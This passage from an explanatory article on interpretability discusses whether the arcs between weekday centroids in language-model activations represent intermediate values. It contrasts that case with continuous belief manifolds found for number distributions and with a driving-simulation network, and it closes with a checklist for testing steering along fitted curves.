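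The null result could mean that the edit was too small or that the model doesn't use the weekday token when it predicts an hour. The researchers ruled out both explanations with an edit of the same size along the difference between "late" and "early" activations, after removing the part that runs along the ring. This edit changed the prediction by 1.8 hours in the early direction and 1.1 hours in the late direction, while a random edit of the same size changed it by less than 0.03 hours. This is the most convincing experiment in the study because it shows that the token carries usable information about time, but not in its position around the ring.

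### Doubt moves activations inwards

The arcs could instead represent uncertainty about the day. If a model gave Monday and Wednesday equal weight, we would expect its activation to lie midway between their centroids, at Tuesday's angle and 0.62 of the full radius.

Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences with different degrees of confidence, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and took the layer 28 activation at the full stop. As the sentences weighted the two days more equally, the activations moved towards the centre. When the named days were two days apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. The angle stayed about 0.2 days from the nearest weekday. Most activations therefore stayed close in angle to one of the two named days, and when the sentence favoured the other day, 76 to 95% of them lay along the line from the centre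 to that day.

The researchers analysed the two groups separately because an average over both would have hidden this. Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. With neighbouring days, however, the two groups were too close to separate cleanly, so the result is least certain for the arcs that the fitted curve fills in.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that uncertainty shifts activations along a dimension separate from the angle. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days to a weekday, and the model became less certain as the number grew. Grouped by the size of that number, the activations formed separate circles, which together made a curved cylinder. Steering around each of the first three circles kept the days in order, but the probability was more spread out on each successive circle.

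### Context moves the whole ring

The arcs might represent something other than clock times or doubt. To search more broadly, Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and projected the final activations into the plane of the ring. At first sight, the activations seemed to fill the arcs. Activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii around their centroid, while neighbouring centroids were only 0.90 radii apart.

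The preceding text could cause this scatter by shifting all the days in the same way or by rotating the activations around the ring. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the final weekday of each excerpt with each of the other six. They then subtracted the average of the seven versions from each, which removes any shared shift but leaves a rotation visible. The scatter fell to 0.23 ring radii, and the activations formed seven clusters.

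If the scatter had been independent for each day, subtracting the average of the seven days would have reduced it only to about 0.60. The shared shift therefore accounts for roughly seven eighths of the squared scatter. The preceding text mostly shifts the whole ring through activation space, sometimes changes its size, and rarely rotates it. An activation can land between Tuesday and Wednesday on the fitted curve just because the ring has moved.

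This test covers typical text, which rarely places an event between two days. Phrases such as "the night from Monday to Tuesday" might still produce intermediate activations, but a random sample would contain too few of these phrases to notice. The intermediate activations might also appear at a different token from the one tested. The researchers checked later positions in web text, but the ring there shrank to about a tenth of its size, and the day mostly couldn't be read from the activations.

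Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one concept, and that its representation may be unusually likely to look discrete because it has only seven values. They also say they don't know what causes activation plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. The high sensitivity between the days could partly depend on the spline, though they point out that anyone who steers along a fitted curve has the same problem. They dispute only that the arcs between the days represent anything, not that the days lie in a circle.

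### A quantity with real values in between

The natural comparison is a quantity whose intermediate values actually occur. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Researchers can choose any mean and read the model's estimate from its output, so they can test both requirements for continuity.

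When σ was fixed at 100 and the mean took nine values from 300 to 700, the activations formed a smooth but strongly curved line. Changing σ with the mean fixed at 500 produced a second curve. Sarfati and colleagues call these curves belief manifolds, where a belief is the model's estimate of the distribution the numbers came from.

They then steered activations from a mean of 300 towards 500. Going halfway along the straight line to the centroid for 700 gave about the right mean but far too wide a distribution. A simple blend would have this effect. An equal mixture of the distributions around 300 and 700 has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of

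√(100² + 200²) ≈ 224.

Following a spline through the centroids shifted the mean while keeping the standard deviation near 100. The output should change this way if the points between centroids represent intermediate values. This never happened with clock time on the weekday ring.

The means were only 50 apart, which makes this an easier test than the weekdays. An equal mixture of the distributions around 450 and 500 has a standard deviation of 103, almost the same as the correct 100. A blend of two neighbours is therefore practically the same as a real intermediate value, and steering between them can't produce a large error. Fitting the curve without the means from 400 to 600 would show how well it predicts values it wasn't fitted to.

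The model doesn't always follow the curve when its own estimate changes. Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 after a thousand numbers. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted distribution became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. During that time, the activations passed through states of greater uncertainty instead of moving along the curve for σ = 100. Linear steering therefore produces a kind of wide distribution that the model also produces on its own, though not the distribution the steering was meant to produce.

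The curve for σ = 100 is also a slice of a larger surface. Sarfati and colleagues couldn't rebuild the activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding the two curves. They note that all their evidence comes from numerical prompts, because continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary language.

Wurgaft and colleagues provide a second continuous case, a car's position as represented in a small network trained to predict the next frame of a simple driving simulation. Steering along the fitted curve moved the car smoothly up a hill in the predicted images, while steering along the straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars. The images are better evidence than the accompanying probabilities, because the researchers calculated the probabilities from distances between the activation and points on the fitted curve.

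### Before steering along a fitted curve

Anyone who wants to steer along such a curve should first look for natural activations between the fitted values. For a quantity such as a mean or a year, this means leaving out a range of values, refitting the curve and checking whether the centroids of the omitted values fall at the right places on it. No weekday falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the test for weekdays needs phrases with an intermediate meaning, plus control phrases of the same length without one. Comparing sentences that differ only in the value helps avoid mistaking a shift of the whole ring for movement along it.

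The steering test needs an output that can express the intermediate value, such as an hour or an average. A question with seven possible answers can only produce a blend of them. It helps to move along the curve in equal steps. It also helps to repeat the test at several layers, because steering close to the output would produce smooth changes even if the states were separate. Flat stretches with jumps between them suggest that the model treats each stretch as one value.

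Controls should include a random edit of the same size and a straight line between neighbouring centroids, and every method should replace the same part of the activation. If the curve does no better than the straight line, its shape adds nothing between neighbouring centroids. An edit in a direction already known to affect the output, like the "late" minus "early" direction, shows whether the test could have detected an effect.

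The edit should also shift the current activation, as in the formula for x, rather than set it to a fixed point, because context moves the ring and a fixed point may lie in the wrong place. If the arcs fail these tests, the centroids are still useful. You can change Monday to Thursday without a curve between them by adding Thursday's centroid and subtracting Monday's.
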